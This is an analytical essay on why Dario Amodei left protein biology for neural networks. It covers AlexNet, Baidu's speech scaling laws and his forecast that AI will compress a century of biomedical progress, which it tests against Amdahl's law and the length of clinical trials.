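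Lazebnik thinks biologists trying to fix a radio could spot and replace a burnt-out part. But if several parts were badly tuned, they would probably fail, because tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. He thinks a trained repairman would succeed because engineers have a standard, quantitative language, the circuit diagram, which lets many ordinary people combine their work on a system that would otherwise require a genius. Biologists mostly draw arrows between their favourite proteins, and these seldom lead to a precise prediction. Lazebnik answers the objection that cells are too complex for engineering methods by saying that things look complex when we understand them badly.

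This is an argument by analogy, and it favors engineers, who build radios from standard parts with known properties. Evolution produced cells without such standards. A repairman can also rely on a diagram someone else drew. Lazebnik admits that his own radio was still broken, partly because its diagram was missing. But his essay is a good answer to the idea that biology is hopeless because no one person can keep all of it in mind.

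### Too slow for the patients

Amodei may instead have meant that researchers make progress too slowly, as his remarks to Douthat and Big Technology suggest. He thought the work needed hundreds or thousands of researchers, and biology already has far more than that. He seems to have been more worried about how well they can work together than about their number, since he told Fridman that specialists were "struggling to combine their knowledge".

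The later history of Lazebnik's field supports him. To illustrate biologists' vagueness, Lazebnik made up a sentence about a "balance" between BCL-2 family proteins that protect cells and others that kill them. Researchers had discovered in the late 1980s that BCL-2 itself keeps cancer cells alive. An early drug against it, navitoclax, also blocked Bcl-xL, which blood platelets need to survive, so patients' platelet counts fell. Chemists then designed venetoclax, which blocks BCL-2 but largely spares Bcl-xL. US regulators approved it for a form of leukaemia in 2016, almost three decades after the discovery, though researchers still had no complete theory of how cells die.

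Medicine has sometimes succeeded with much less understanding of the biology. Edward Jenner vaccinated against smallpox in 1796, almost a century before anyone discovered viruses. Psychiatrists have used lithium for bipolar disorder since 1949 and still debate how it works. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, one faulty enzyme drives the disease, like the burnt-out part in Lazebnik's radio. In 2001, regulators approved imatinib, which blocks that enzyme, and most patients now live nearly as long as other people their age.

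Successes like these are easy to pick in hindsight, and they are weak evidence about the diseases that remain. Researchers may have first cured the diseases caused by a broken part and left those caused by badly tuned parts, such as Alzheimer's disease, for later. Progress could therefore slow even as knowledge grows. That would make biology slow and expensive for humans, but Amodei's words to Kamath suggest a worse problem, that biology may be beyond human understanding.

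### No explanation that people could learn

Taken literally, "too complicated for humans to understand" means that no explanation of cells is short enough for people to learn and use, however long they work at it. Researchers' failure to find such an explanation so far is weak evidence that none exists, as an experiment on a computer chip shows.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied Lazebnik's idea to a more complex machine and actually did the analysis. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in Atari's early games console. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so a computer could simulate every one of them exactly. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour,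 and studied the chip with the standard methods of neuroscience while each game started up.

They first disabled transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Losing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and none is specialised for a game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that some were specialised for Donkey Kong.

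Other methods were just as misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet the activity of 64 together was far from independent. Neuroscientists had found the same combination in the retina, and Amodei's colleagues at Princeton based their model on it. Because the chip produces it too, researchers can learn little about what a system is for by finding it.

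Jonas and Kording did better with a method that searched for a few underlying signals that could account for the activity of all the transistors. Some of the signals they found matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But no method revealed what an engineering student learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers using circuits made of simple logic gates.

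A small team designed this chip, so an explanation that people can learn exists. Researchers with perfect data on every transistor still did not find it by these methods. Biologists could likewise fail for decades to understand cells that are understandable. However, the experiment gives no reason to think that cells are understandable, because they evolved and did not have to be simple enough for a team of engineers to understand. Jonas and Kording similarly argue that if the brain is not simple, guessing and testing models may never lead to the right one.

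They also describe their own use of the methods as naive. They recorded only the start of each game, and say it would have been more revealing to make the chip repeat a single operation, such as an addition. A good experimenter would try that early on. The chip study is therefore a stronger argument against collecting data without a theory than against biology as a whole.

### Looking for a simpler description

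William Bialek, the physicist who worked with Amodei on the retina, has spent much of his career looking for simple descriptions of complicated living things. *Searching for simplicity* (Stephens, Osborne and Bialek, 2010) describes one of the clearest successes. Researchers filmed a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, as it crawled across a plate, and recorded its shape as the angle of its body at 100 points. Mixtures of four basic shapes accounted for about 95% of the variation in those 100 angles.

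The researchers then modelled how the mixture changed from one video frame to the next, 1/32 of a second later. The model predicted that a worm crawling forward would reverse after 15.7 seconds on average, and real worms took 16.3. This is impressive because the model could learn about reversal times only from those frame-to-frame changes.

The simplicity depended on choosing the right measurements. When Stephens and colleagues described the same worms by the pixels in their pictures, the variation was spread over hundreds of dimensions. A list of a million proteoforms may likewise be accurate but a poor starting point for a theory. The 75 common forms of histone H4 are a small hint that a shorter description is possible.

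But nobody has found such a description for all the proteins in a cell. The worm's four shapes also leave out the nerves and muscles that produce them, and a doctor usually needs to know which part to change. Bialek's work shows that some biological systems are much simpler than they look, but not that all of them are.

Amodei's literal claim therefore remains unproven. He was more cautious with Fridman, calling it an "instinct" that AI could become much better than humans at understanding biology. That could be true even if humans can eventually understand cells, and it is easier to defend than what he told Kamath.

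### Whether prediction would be enough

An AI that predicted what cells do could help people understand cells, or it could make it less necessary for people to understand them. The simulated chip shows that prediction is different from understanding, because someone can run the simulation and predict the state of every transistor at every moment without learning how the chip works.

It does make experiments very easy to run, and an accurate AI model of a cell would do the same. In the earlier example, a biologist could test all 3,072 proteoforms on a computer in an afternoon. If seven of the ten phosphorylation sites made no difference, only 3 × 2³ = 24 kinds of protein would be left to explain, which is few enough for a person to study. But the model would have to be right about combinations nobody had measured, and researchers would have to check at least some of them in real cells.

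For many medical purposes, a prediction would be enough without an explanation. Doctors already prescribe lithium without agreeing on why it works. But the model would have to predict what happens when somebody intervenes, which is harder than predicting what usually happens. The levels of two proteins may rise together in a disease even though blocking one would do nothing to the other. Jonas and Kording tried to map influences within their chip by checking whether past activity in one part helped to predict activity in another. They found some real connections, but when the chip ran Pitfall, they missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the other registers.

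People also need some understanding to notice when a prediction is right for the wrong reason, as Sorace and Zhan did with the ovarian cancer data. A neural network that combined thousands of measurements might depend on a similar flaw in the samples, and nobody could spot it from a list of inputs.

Biologists could then study the network itself. Amodei told Kamath that he had been "amazed" by what researchers had found inside neural networks, including circuits that keep track of rhymes in poetry. If biologists could do the same with a network trained on cells, they might learn rules of biology that they had not discovered themselves. A network is easier to study than a cell, because researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment exactly. But Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with their chip, and these were not enough with the methods they used.

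## Why he turned to neural networks

By 2012, Amodei had been working on proteins for about a year, and few scientists expected neural networks to help with a problem like his. They had fallen out of fashion among computer scientists, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Many people changed their minds that autumn, after the neural network AlexNet identified objects in photographs.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

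ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories, hand-labelled by people recruited online. Fei-Fei Li's group built it at Princeton and then Stanford, the two universities where Amodei worked in biology. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of the photographs in 1,000 categories. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the results were directly comparable because every team trained on the same pictures and faced the same test.

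A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, because many pictures contain several objects. Its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. The best program in 2010 had an error of 28.2%. In 2012, AlexNet reached 16.4%, while the runner-up had 26.2%, according to *Deep Image* (2015), a paper from Baidu. On a test of 100,000 photographs, AlexNet therefore made nearly 10,000 fewer mistakes than the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, puts teams from Oxford and Xerox at about 27%, so AlexNet's rivals were close to each other and far behind it. The organisers also list 15.3% for AlexNet's team, but the team used extra training photographs for that entry.

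For most of the rival systems, programmers chose in advance which features to measure, such as edges and textures, then trained a fairly simple program to sort pictures by those measurements. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, gave AlexNet the raw pixels, and it learned the features during training. The network had about 650,000 units and 60 million weights in eight layers.

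The first five layers were convolutional, which means that units in different places share the same weights. This works because an edge looks much the same anywhere in a picture. Each unit in the first layer received a square of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it needed 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used 96 sets of weights and applied each set across the whole picture, so the layer needed 96 × 363 = 34,848 weights. Separate weights for each of the layer's 290,400 units would have required about 105 million.

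They trained the network on graphics processors, chips developed mainly for video games. These chips can do thousands of multiplications at once, which suits a neural network because the units in one layer can be computed independently. The team split AlexNet between two gaming cards and ran through the training photographs about 90 times in five or six days. The network's size was limited by the cards' memory and by how long the researchers were willing to train it, and they expected faster processors and more data to improve their results.

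Few of AlexNet's main ingredients were new. Yann LeCun's convolutional networks were reading handwritten digits by 1989 and bank cheques in the 1990s. In 2011, a Swiss team used similar networks on graphics processors to recognise German traffic signs more accurately than people could. AlexNet was more persuasive because its task was much broader and it won by such a large margin, in a contest where specialists had spent two years improving the older methods.

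### From photographs to biology

Amodei's conclusion went well beyond what the contest results showed. As he told Kamath, he thought neural networks resembled the brain in some ways but could outgrow it, and so might learn biology.

By 2014, there was modest evidence that neural networks resembled the brain. After training, parts of AlexNet's first layer responded to edges at particular angles, much as some cells in the visual cortex do. In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared networks with recordings from monkeys' brains, and found that networks better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting how the neurons would respond. But in December 2013, a group that included Sutskever had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misidentify a picture. Children, unlike these networks, also learn to recognise a cat without seeing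 hundreds of labelled ones. Amodei thought human brains could not manage the work he had in mind, so resembling them was a weak qualification for it, and his argument rested mainly on size.

The evidence on size was better, at least for pictures. By 2014, the winning error rate had fallen to 6.66%, not far from the 5.1% that one well-practised person had achieved. The networks had become much deeper, with around 20 layers, but not all of them had become larger. Google's winning network in 2014 had about a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet, while the runner-up from Oxford had more than twice as many. Better design therefore accounted for some of the improvement.

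It was mostly a bet that neural networks would learn biology, though there were some encouraging results. In late 2012, students of Hinton's won a contest run by the drug company Merck to predict how strongly molecules would act on biological targets. In 2014, Brendan Frey's group in Toronto used a neural network to predict how splicing would differ between five mouse tissues. Splicing was one of the complications Amodei later listed for Kamath. Both predictions were narrow, though, and neither showed which protein would reveal a tumour.

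Biology also lacked anything like ImageNet for most of its important questions. Anyone can label a photograph of a cat in a few seconds, but labeling a protein as a useful sign of cancer takes blood samples, a diagnosis for each patient and often years of waiting. A larger network would not have made up for the missing samples. Amodei's main mass spectrometry experiment consisted of 120 runs, while AlexNet was trained on about 1.2 million photographs.

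He also hoped AI would do more than improve data analysis. Big Technology reports that he came to think it might eventually do the work of the thousands of researchers that biology seemed to need. In 2014, no network could read a scientific paper and plan the next experiment, and neither AlexNet nor the splicing program was much evidence that one ever would.

Amodei still considered the question open three years later. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin (2017) asked him whether a very intelligent machine could quickly solve problems such as ageing. Amodei guessed that machines could "make things happen pretty fast". But he said biology might turn out to be an "exponentially complicated combinatorial problem", or that data and experiments might limit progress, and he didn't think anyone knew.

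### Hired for his code

Amodei considered founding a start-up, then leaned towards Google. Meanwhile, Baidu had given Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped start Google Brain, a budget of $100 million for AI. Ng contacted Amodei, who applied to Baidu.

Ng's team was unsure how to judge the application. Greg Diamos, an early member, told Big Technology that Amodei's background was impressive but in biology rather than machine learning. After looking at the code Amodei had written at Stanford, Diamos thought that "anyone who can write this has got to be an amazingly good programmer" and encouraged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014, aged 31.

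Diamos does not specify the code, but software for mass spectrometry is the most likely candidate. If so, the protein research that discouraged Amodei also helped him leave it. He was fairly new to machine learning. He told Wiblin that he had done none until he was 28 or 29, which would have been in about 2011 or 2012, around the time he arrived at Stanford.

Amodei told Kamath that computing power also drew him out of academia. This reason fits 2014 better than 2012, since the Toronto team had trained AlexNet at a university on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. By 2015, Baidu was training a single speech network for several days on as many as 16 graphics processors, using around 12,000 hours of recordings. Few university groups had that many recordings, and even fewer had the processors. In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that a teenager could still start learning the field with one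 $1,000 card, but he advised researchers to prefer industrial laboratories, partly because they had more computing power.

Amodei also seems to have liked the type of work. In a 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how he had formed his views. Amodei replied that his task at Baidu was simply to make the best speech recognition system possible, whereas a postdoctoral researcher has to find an idea that "seems clever and new". His Princeton supervisor had noticed the same preference years earlier.

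### Smooth gains from more data

Most specialists told Amodei that progress would need new algorithms. He first tried simpler changes to the speech network, such as adding layers, training it for longer, or giving it new recordings instead of repeating old ones. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes seeing a network with 30 million weights and wondering what would happen with 50 million. The networks kept improving, and he calls the experience "beginner's luck".

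He told Fridman that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days", but the team published some measurements in its December 2015 paper on a system called Deep Speech 2. Amodei is the first author only because the list is alphabetical. The team trained the same network on different amounts of English speech and measured its word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words spoken.

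The results come close to a scaling law, which usually has this form:

*E* = *a* / *D*ᵇ

*E* is the error, *D* is the amount of data, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers find by experiment. The same form works if the number of weights or the amount of computing replaces *D*. Each doubling of *D* lowers the error by the same percentage, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

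With 1,200 hours of speech, Baidu's error was 13.80%. With ten times as much, it was 8.46%. Dividing one by the other removes *a* and leaves 10ᵇ = 13.80 ÷ 8.46 = 1.63, so *b* is about 0.21. Each doubling of the data should then cut the error by about 14%. The team's other measurements provide a check:

| Hours of speech | Error predicted by the formula | Error measured |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 22.5% | 29.2% |
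| 1,200 | Used to find *b* | 13.8% |
| 2,400 | 11.9% | 11.7% |
| 6,000 | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| 12,000 | Used to find *b* | 8.5% |

The formula works well between 1,200 and 12,000 hours, but is badly wrong at 120. By this formula, Baidu would have needed about 26 times as much speech, or more than 300,000 hours, to halve the error again.

Amodei told Big Technology that these "very smooth trends" had a big impact on him. Diamos called the discovery the most significant he had seen in his life. At first, Amodei assumed that it applied only to speech. Shortly before OpenAI began, he met Sutskever, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Over the next few years, Amodei saw similar patterns in robotics and in the computer game Dota. OpenAI's first GPT language model then convinced him that text was the best place to apply these patterns, because there was so much of it.

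In 2020, Amodei and his OpenAI colleagues published a scaling law for language models. They found that the loss in predicting the next piece of text was proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.076, provided data and computing power were not in short supply. Ten times as many weights cut the loss by 16%. By their formula, going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion should lower the loss from 2.30 to 1.60. The typical probability that the network assigned to the correct next piece of text would double from 10% to 20%.

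Amodei explained the idea to Kamath by comparing it to a chemical reaction, which stops if one ingredient runs out. The ingredients are data, computing power and the size of the network. Finding the right proportions took longer than finding the principle. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that the largest language models, including GPT-3, had been trained on far too little data for their size.

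Nobody has fully explained why the trends are so smooth. Amodei's guess draws on his training in physics, where many natural processes produce a few large effects and a long, regular tail of smaller ones. Language might be similar, with a few common patterns and many rarer ones, so each increase in a network's size would capture a little more of the tail. He told Fridman that this was "pure speculation", and that scaling laws are "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe.

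Amodei also could not have used a scaling law to predict whether a network would learn biology, because a scaling law predicts an average error on the kind of data used in training. He told Patel that this average was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that particular abilities, such as arithmetic, could appear abruptly. He compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to forecast than any one day.

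This history casts doubt on one detail of the Kamath interview, in which Amodei includes the potential to "scale better" among his first thoughts about AlexNet. He told Patel that his view of scaling formed gradually between 2014 and 2017, and that he had not expected the speech results to apply elsewhere. He may well have thought in 2012 that networks would grow, as the Toronto researchers did. His confidence that size would be enough came after he had left biology, so it can't have been a reason for leaving.

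### How his explanation has changed

Amodei has explained his move into AI many times. Ross Douthat's interview with him for the New York Times, for example, came out only 12 days before Kamath's, on the date given by New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026), a blog post about it. Seven of the accounts, in order, emphasise different things:

| Date | Source | Reason or interest described |
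|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Wiblin | Understanding intelligence by building it |
| 2023 | Patel | A long-standing interest in intelligence, and AI that finally worked |
| November 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | No reason given in his account of joining Baidu, but biology described as hard for humans |
| 2025 | Bloomberg Businessweek | The slow pace of laboratory work, and an early reading of Kurzweil |
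| July 2025 | Big Technology | His father's death, and biology's complexity |
| 12 February 2026 | Sozai, for the Douthat interview | Biology's complexity, and slow progress in medicine |
| 24 February 2026 | The Singju Post, for the Kamath interview | Biology's complexity, and the wish to cure disease |

Amodei's account of the moment he turned to neural networks barely changes between interviews. He told Wiblin that AI had begun "really working", and told Patel, Bloomberg Businessweek and Kamath much the same about the advances of around 2012. However, he has given considerably different descriptions of what he wanted AI for.

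In 2017, Amodei said he had done his doctorate to understand intelligence through the brain. By the end of a "short postdoc", he felt it might be better to build parts of an intelligence than to study "the messiness of the brain". This explanation fits his research on the retina, which was a good place to learn how groups of neurons work but a roundabout way to cure disease. It does not explain why he then spent three years on proteins and cancer, and his wish to cure disease explains that choice much better.

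The early interest in intelligence has some independent support. His sister Daniela told Bloomberg Businessweek that he first became interested in AI at college, after reading *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human intelligence by 2029. Amodei told Patel that he had read Kurzweil by 2005 but thought the technology of the time was nowhere close. AlexNet therefore revived an old interest that the Kamath interview leaves out.

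Jade Wang, who dated Amodei in the early 2010s, supports the medical motive. She told Big Technology that his father's death had shaped his path ever since. Her account carries some weight because she knew Amodei while he was changing fields, but she too was speaking more than ten years later and was not a neutral witness.

Amodei had also partly stated the medical motive before he led a company. In 2017, when he was a researcher at OpenAI, then a non-profit, he told Wiblin that AI could eventually end disease and give people much more control over their own biology. He said biology was a good way to help people, but AI felt like "getting to the root of problems". He added that he had no interest in getting rich from it. He already worked in AI, so he had some reason to speak well of it, but he was not yet selling anything to drug companies.

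His despair over biology's complexity appears later in the record. Among these seven accounts, Big Technology's is the first to give it as a reason for the move, and it was published more than ten years after he left Stanford and four years after he co-founded Anthropic. The two interviews of February 2026 add little independent support, because by then he was telling interviewers nearly the same story.

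The explanations could all be true. Kurzweil's book presents AI partly as a route to longer and healthier lives, so a student who read it could easily have been interested in both intelligence and medicine. Amodei was also answering different questions. Wiblin's listeners wanted advice about careers in AI, while Douthat had asked what AI was for, and curing disease is an obvious answer.

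## What he came to expect of AI in biology

When Amodei joined Baidu in 2014, he had little evidence that a neural network could do a biologist's work. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) argued that AI would soon do that work, and predicted that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century".

The 5 to 10 years start only when "powerful AI" exists. By this Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can work on a task alone for days or weeks, and it can direct people or control laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

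He measures progress by what human biologists "would have achieved" in the same century without AI. He therefore assumes that people would eventually solve most of these problems on their own. This doesn't flatly contradict what he told Kamath, since cures don't always require understanding, but it fits better with the milder complaint that human researchers are too slow.

### A biologist instead of a data analyst

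Amodei's protein measurements from Stanford, which he mentions in the essay, were noisy and left out which type of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it had been, and what stage of growth or division the cell had reached. Software can't recover that information once a laboratory has ground up the tissue. Many biologists doubt the value of AI for this reason, and Amodei quotes their usual phrase, "Garbage in, garbage out".

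Amodei accepts the point about software that only analyses data, but he expects AI to become a "virtual biologist" that does everything a biologist does. It would choose the question, design the experiment, and have robots or people carry it out. If the data were poor, it would invent a better way to collect them. He had done this himself when he helped to build the electrode array at Princeton and the overlapping windows at Stanford, but one person could do only a limited amount of this work.

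Amodei's answer to the despair he felt at Stanford is that the right tool can "cut through intrinsic complexity", so no person or machine has to keep every form of every protein in mind. CRISPR, for example, lets a biologist disable almost any gene and see what happens, even without understanding most of the cell.

### The case for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei's argument starts from the claim that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He guesses that about one major discovery is made each year, and that together they account for more than half of the progress. Most of his examples are ways to measure or change living things, such as gene sequencing, advanced microscopes, and optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. CRISPR is the example he uses most. It relies on a bacterial enzyme that cuts DNA wherever it matches a short guide RNA, so a researcher can target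 a different gene by changing the guide.

He then argues that these discoveries are scarce because talent is scarce. A small number of researchers make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Successful projects have often been cheap and had few believers, so money doesn't seem to be the main constraint.

Finally, many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so millions of virtual biologists could work on them at once. Amodei concludes that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold, which would give 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is even open to 1,000 years' worth in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years' worth in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

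Parag Mallick, Amodei's former supervisor, read drafts of *Machines of Loving Grace* and suggested one of its points. The essay has no data on how often major discoveries occur or how much progress they cause, and Amodei presents his figures for both as guesses.

The tenfold figure also assumes that the rest of progress speeds up along with the major discoveries. If major discoveries cause half of all progress, and AI makes only those ten times as frequent, total progress rises by a factor of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5. Amodei believes the other half would speed up too, because he thinks everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries.

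The history of CRISPR supports Amodei less than he suggests. He writes that biologists had known about it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Japanese researchers found the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. In 2005, three groups reported that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. In 2007, researchers at a food company showed that the system protects bacteria from viral infection, and in 2012 others turned it into a programmable tool. Once biologists understood what CRISPR did, they needed about five years, not 25, to make it a programmable tool. But the clue reported in 2005 came from comparing sequences in databases, which an AI could do very quickly.

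Repeat discoveries are also weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better equipment and first choice of students, all of which make a second easier. Virtual biologists would not automatically have those advantages.

### What he thinks a century of progress would bring

Amodei expects the compressed century to bring reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and cures for most genetic and mental illness. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more, and that people could live to 150.

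He points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer deaths this century. If that continued, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, but would take 148 years to fall by his figure of 95%. AI would therefore have to improve on the existing trend as well as speed it up.

He suspects that longer lives depend most on a reliable biomarker of ageing, which would let researchers see within months whether a treatment works. Biomarkers were also the subject of his Stanford research. A biomarker of ageing would have to remain accurate even when researchers designed treatments to improve its readings. This is hard to confirm, as in cancer screening, where yearly CA-125 tests led to earlier diagnoses of ovarian cancer without reducing deaths. Researchers would eventually have to check a biomarker of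 ageing against how long people lived.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use "marginal returns" for the benefit of adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An extra pilot helps an air force a lot if it has spare planes, but hardly at all if it doesn't. Amodei suggests treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much faster a task would go if the people doing it were smarter and nothing else changed.

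He lists five things that can limit the benefit. The search for cancer biomarkers has run into versions of all of them:

| Limit | Example from the essay | Parallel in the biomarker search |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | Waiting years to see which blood donors develop cancer |
| Missing data | Physicists can't choose between theories without a larger accelerator | Few stored samples from people who later became ill |
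| Intrinsic complexity | The orbits of three bodies are chaotic | Protein changes that affect each other |
| Human constraints | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Consent, approval and proof that a test saves lives |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | A tiny tumour contains only so many molecules |

The returns to intelligence can therefore vary a great deal within one project. A smarter researcher might need only an afternoon to find a much better way to separate overlapping spectra, but could do little to shorten a screening trial that counts deaths over 20 years.

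Amodei thinks intelligence will gradually make it possible to get around most of these limits, except physical laws. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or persuade governments to simplify trials. He also expects the same limits to apply to AI that designs better AI, since even a smarter system would have to wait for the same cells to grow.

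Intrinsic complexity is the limit that most resembles his earlier reason for despair. He concedes that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can. If cells were chaotic in the ways that matter for disease, AI would be nearly as helpless as humans, and he doesn't show that they aren't. His best evidence is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, which he describes as a narrow tool that succeeded where decades of careful physics had not.

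### Where he would put his money

When Kamath asked which stock he would buy, Amodei declined to name one, but picked biotech as an industry and said "we're about to cure a lot of diseases". According to The Singju Post, he was most optimistic about treatments that researchers can reprogram, and mentioned mRNA vaccines, peptide drugs and cell therapies.

He explained the appeal of peptides by comparing them with small molecules, the kind of drug in most pills. A small molecule has "only so many degrees of freedom", he said, so improving one property tends to make another worse. A peptide has an "almost digital property", because a chemist can substitute individual amino acids.

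Aspirin and imatinib are small molecules, with about 20 and 70 atoms respectively. The same few atoms have to bind to the target, dissolve, survive the liver and avoid other proteins. Chemists may also have to work out a new way to make each new small molecule. Peptides are much easier to make to order. Since the 1960s, chemists have been able to build them one amino acid at a time, using much the same steps for any sequence, so an AI can propose a sequence and a laboratory can usually make it.

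Amodei is therefore right that peptides suit computer design, but the reason is how their possible sequences are organised, not how many there are. A peptide of 31 amino acids has 20³¹, or about 2 × 10⁴⁰, possible sequences, fewer than the 10⁶⁰ commonly estimated for small molecules. There are only 31 × 19 = 589 ways to change one amino acid in a given sequence, and a laboratory could test them all. If every change had an independent effect, those tests would be enough to find the best sequence. In practice the changes interact, and they also involve trade-offs, since one that improves binding may make the peptide clump together or provoke the immune system.

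Peptides also have two weaknesses that Amodei didn't mention to Kamath. The body breaks them down quickly, and they are hard to deliver. GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite and blood sugar, lasts about two minutes in the blood. Chemists at Novo Nordisk turned it into semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, which has a half-life of about a week. They replaced two amino acids, one of them with an artificial version that resists the enzyme responsible for cutting GLP-1. They also attached a fatty chain that sticks to albumin, an abundant blood protein. The substitutions fit Amodei's description well, but the fatty chain required chemistry beyond the 20 standard amino acids.

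Most peptide drugs still require an injection, because the gut digests peptides and absorbs little of what is left. Semaglutide also comes as a pill, but a patient taking 14 milligrams a day swallows 98 milligrams a week, while a typical weekly injection for diabetes contains 1 milligram. Most peptides can't easily enter cells either. The cancer drugs imatinib and venetoclax, which block proteins inside cells, are small molecules. Eli Lilly has also developed a small-molecule pill, orforglipron, that acts on the same target as semaglutide. Peptides are most promising for targets in the blood or on the surface of cells, and even there, finding a sequence that binds is only part of developing a drug.

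CAR-T, the cell therapy Amodei described to Kamath, is programmable in a similar way. Doctors take immune cells called T cells from a patient, add a gene for a receptor that recognises a protein on the cancer, and put the cells back. In principle, researchers can aim the treatment at another cancer by changing the part of the receptor that recognises the protein. CAR-T has worked best against blood cancers. Several of the approved treatments target CD19, a protein that is also on healthy B cells, which patients can live without. Solid tumours rarely carry a protein that vital organs lack. Before researchers can program the cells to attack a tumour, they have to find a protein that marks it, and that is close to the problem Amodei was working on at Stanford.

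### Amdahl's law and the ten-year drug

Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law to Kamath while discussing Indian software companies. If you speed up some parts of a process, the parts you haven't sped up become the bottleneck. He meant it partly as reassurance, because a company's relationships with customers could matter more once AI made software cheap to write. The law is also a good test of the compressed century, though he didn't apply it to medicine in that conversation.

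The computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward the idea in 1967. In its usual form, if a fraction *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster, the new time is:

new time = old time × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, and AI does four years of that work ten times faster. Those four years shrink to 0.4, the other six stay the same, and the whole programme takes 6.4 years. If AI did that part instantly, the programme would still take six years.

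| Share AI can speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.4 years | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 70% | 3.7 years | 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 95% | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

To make a programme ten times faster, AI must be able to speed up steps that take at least 90% of the time. If they take exactly 90%, it would have to do them instantly. Speeding up a short step saves little overall. In *Can AI cure cancer?*, Constantin (2026) quotes a letter in which Anthropic's founders say their work can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". If that saved three months, a ten-year programme would be 2.5% shorter.

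However, the law describes how long one drug takes, while Amodei's prediction is about how many advances arrive in total. Companies could start ten times as many programmes at once. Suppose they do, and each takes 6.4 years. For the first 6.4 years, new drugs come only from older programmes, at the old rate. For the remaining 3.6 years of the decade, they arrive ten times as fast. The decade therefore produces 6.4 + 3.6 × 10 = 42.4 years' worth of new drugs, and its first five years produce only five years' worth. (This leaves out any speed-up of programmes already under way.)

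Amodei assumes a much shorter delay, about one year from start to finish for a drug that works very well. The same calculation gives 1 + 9 × 10 = 91 years' worth in a decade and 41 in five years, which is close to his prediction. A short delay also lets researchers learn from failures, because ten years is long enough for several one-year attempts but only one 6.4-year attempt. His forecast for medicine therefore depends at least as much on the length of clinical trials as on how clever AI becomes.

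### Can clinical trials take a year?

People who develop drugs mostly disagree with forecasts like Amodei's. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called them "complete BS", according to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (2026). Leiden said Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies on 10,000 drug compounds, and that none had independently produced a viable drug. Shrivastav adds that experiments, animal tests, human trials and regulation take up much of the 10 to 12 years needed to develop a drug.

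The Vertex test is evidence against the AI tools that companies were selling, but weaker evidence against a system that could run the whole programme. Amodei responds to the point about trials by arguing that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it helps.

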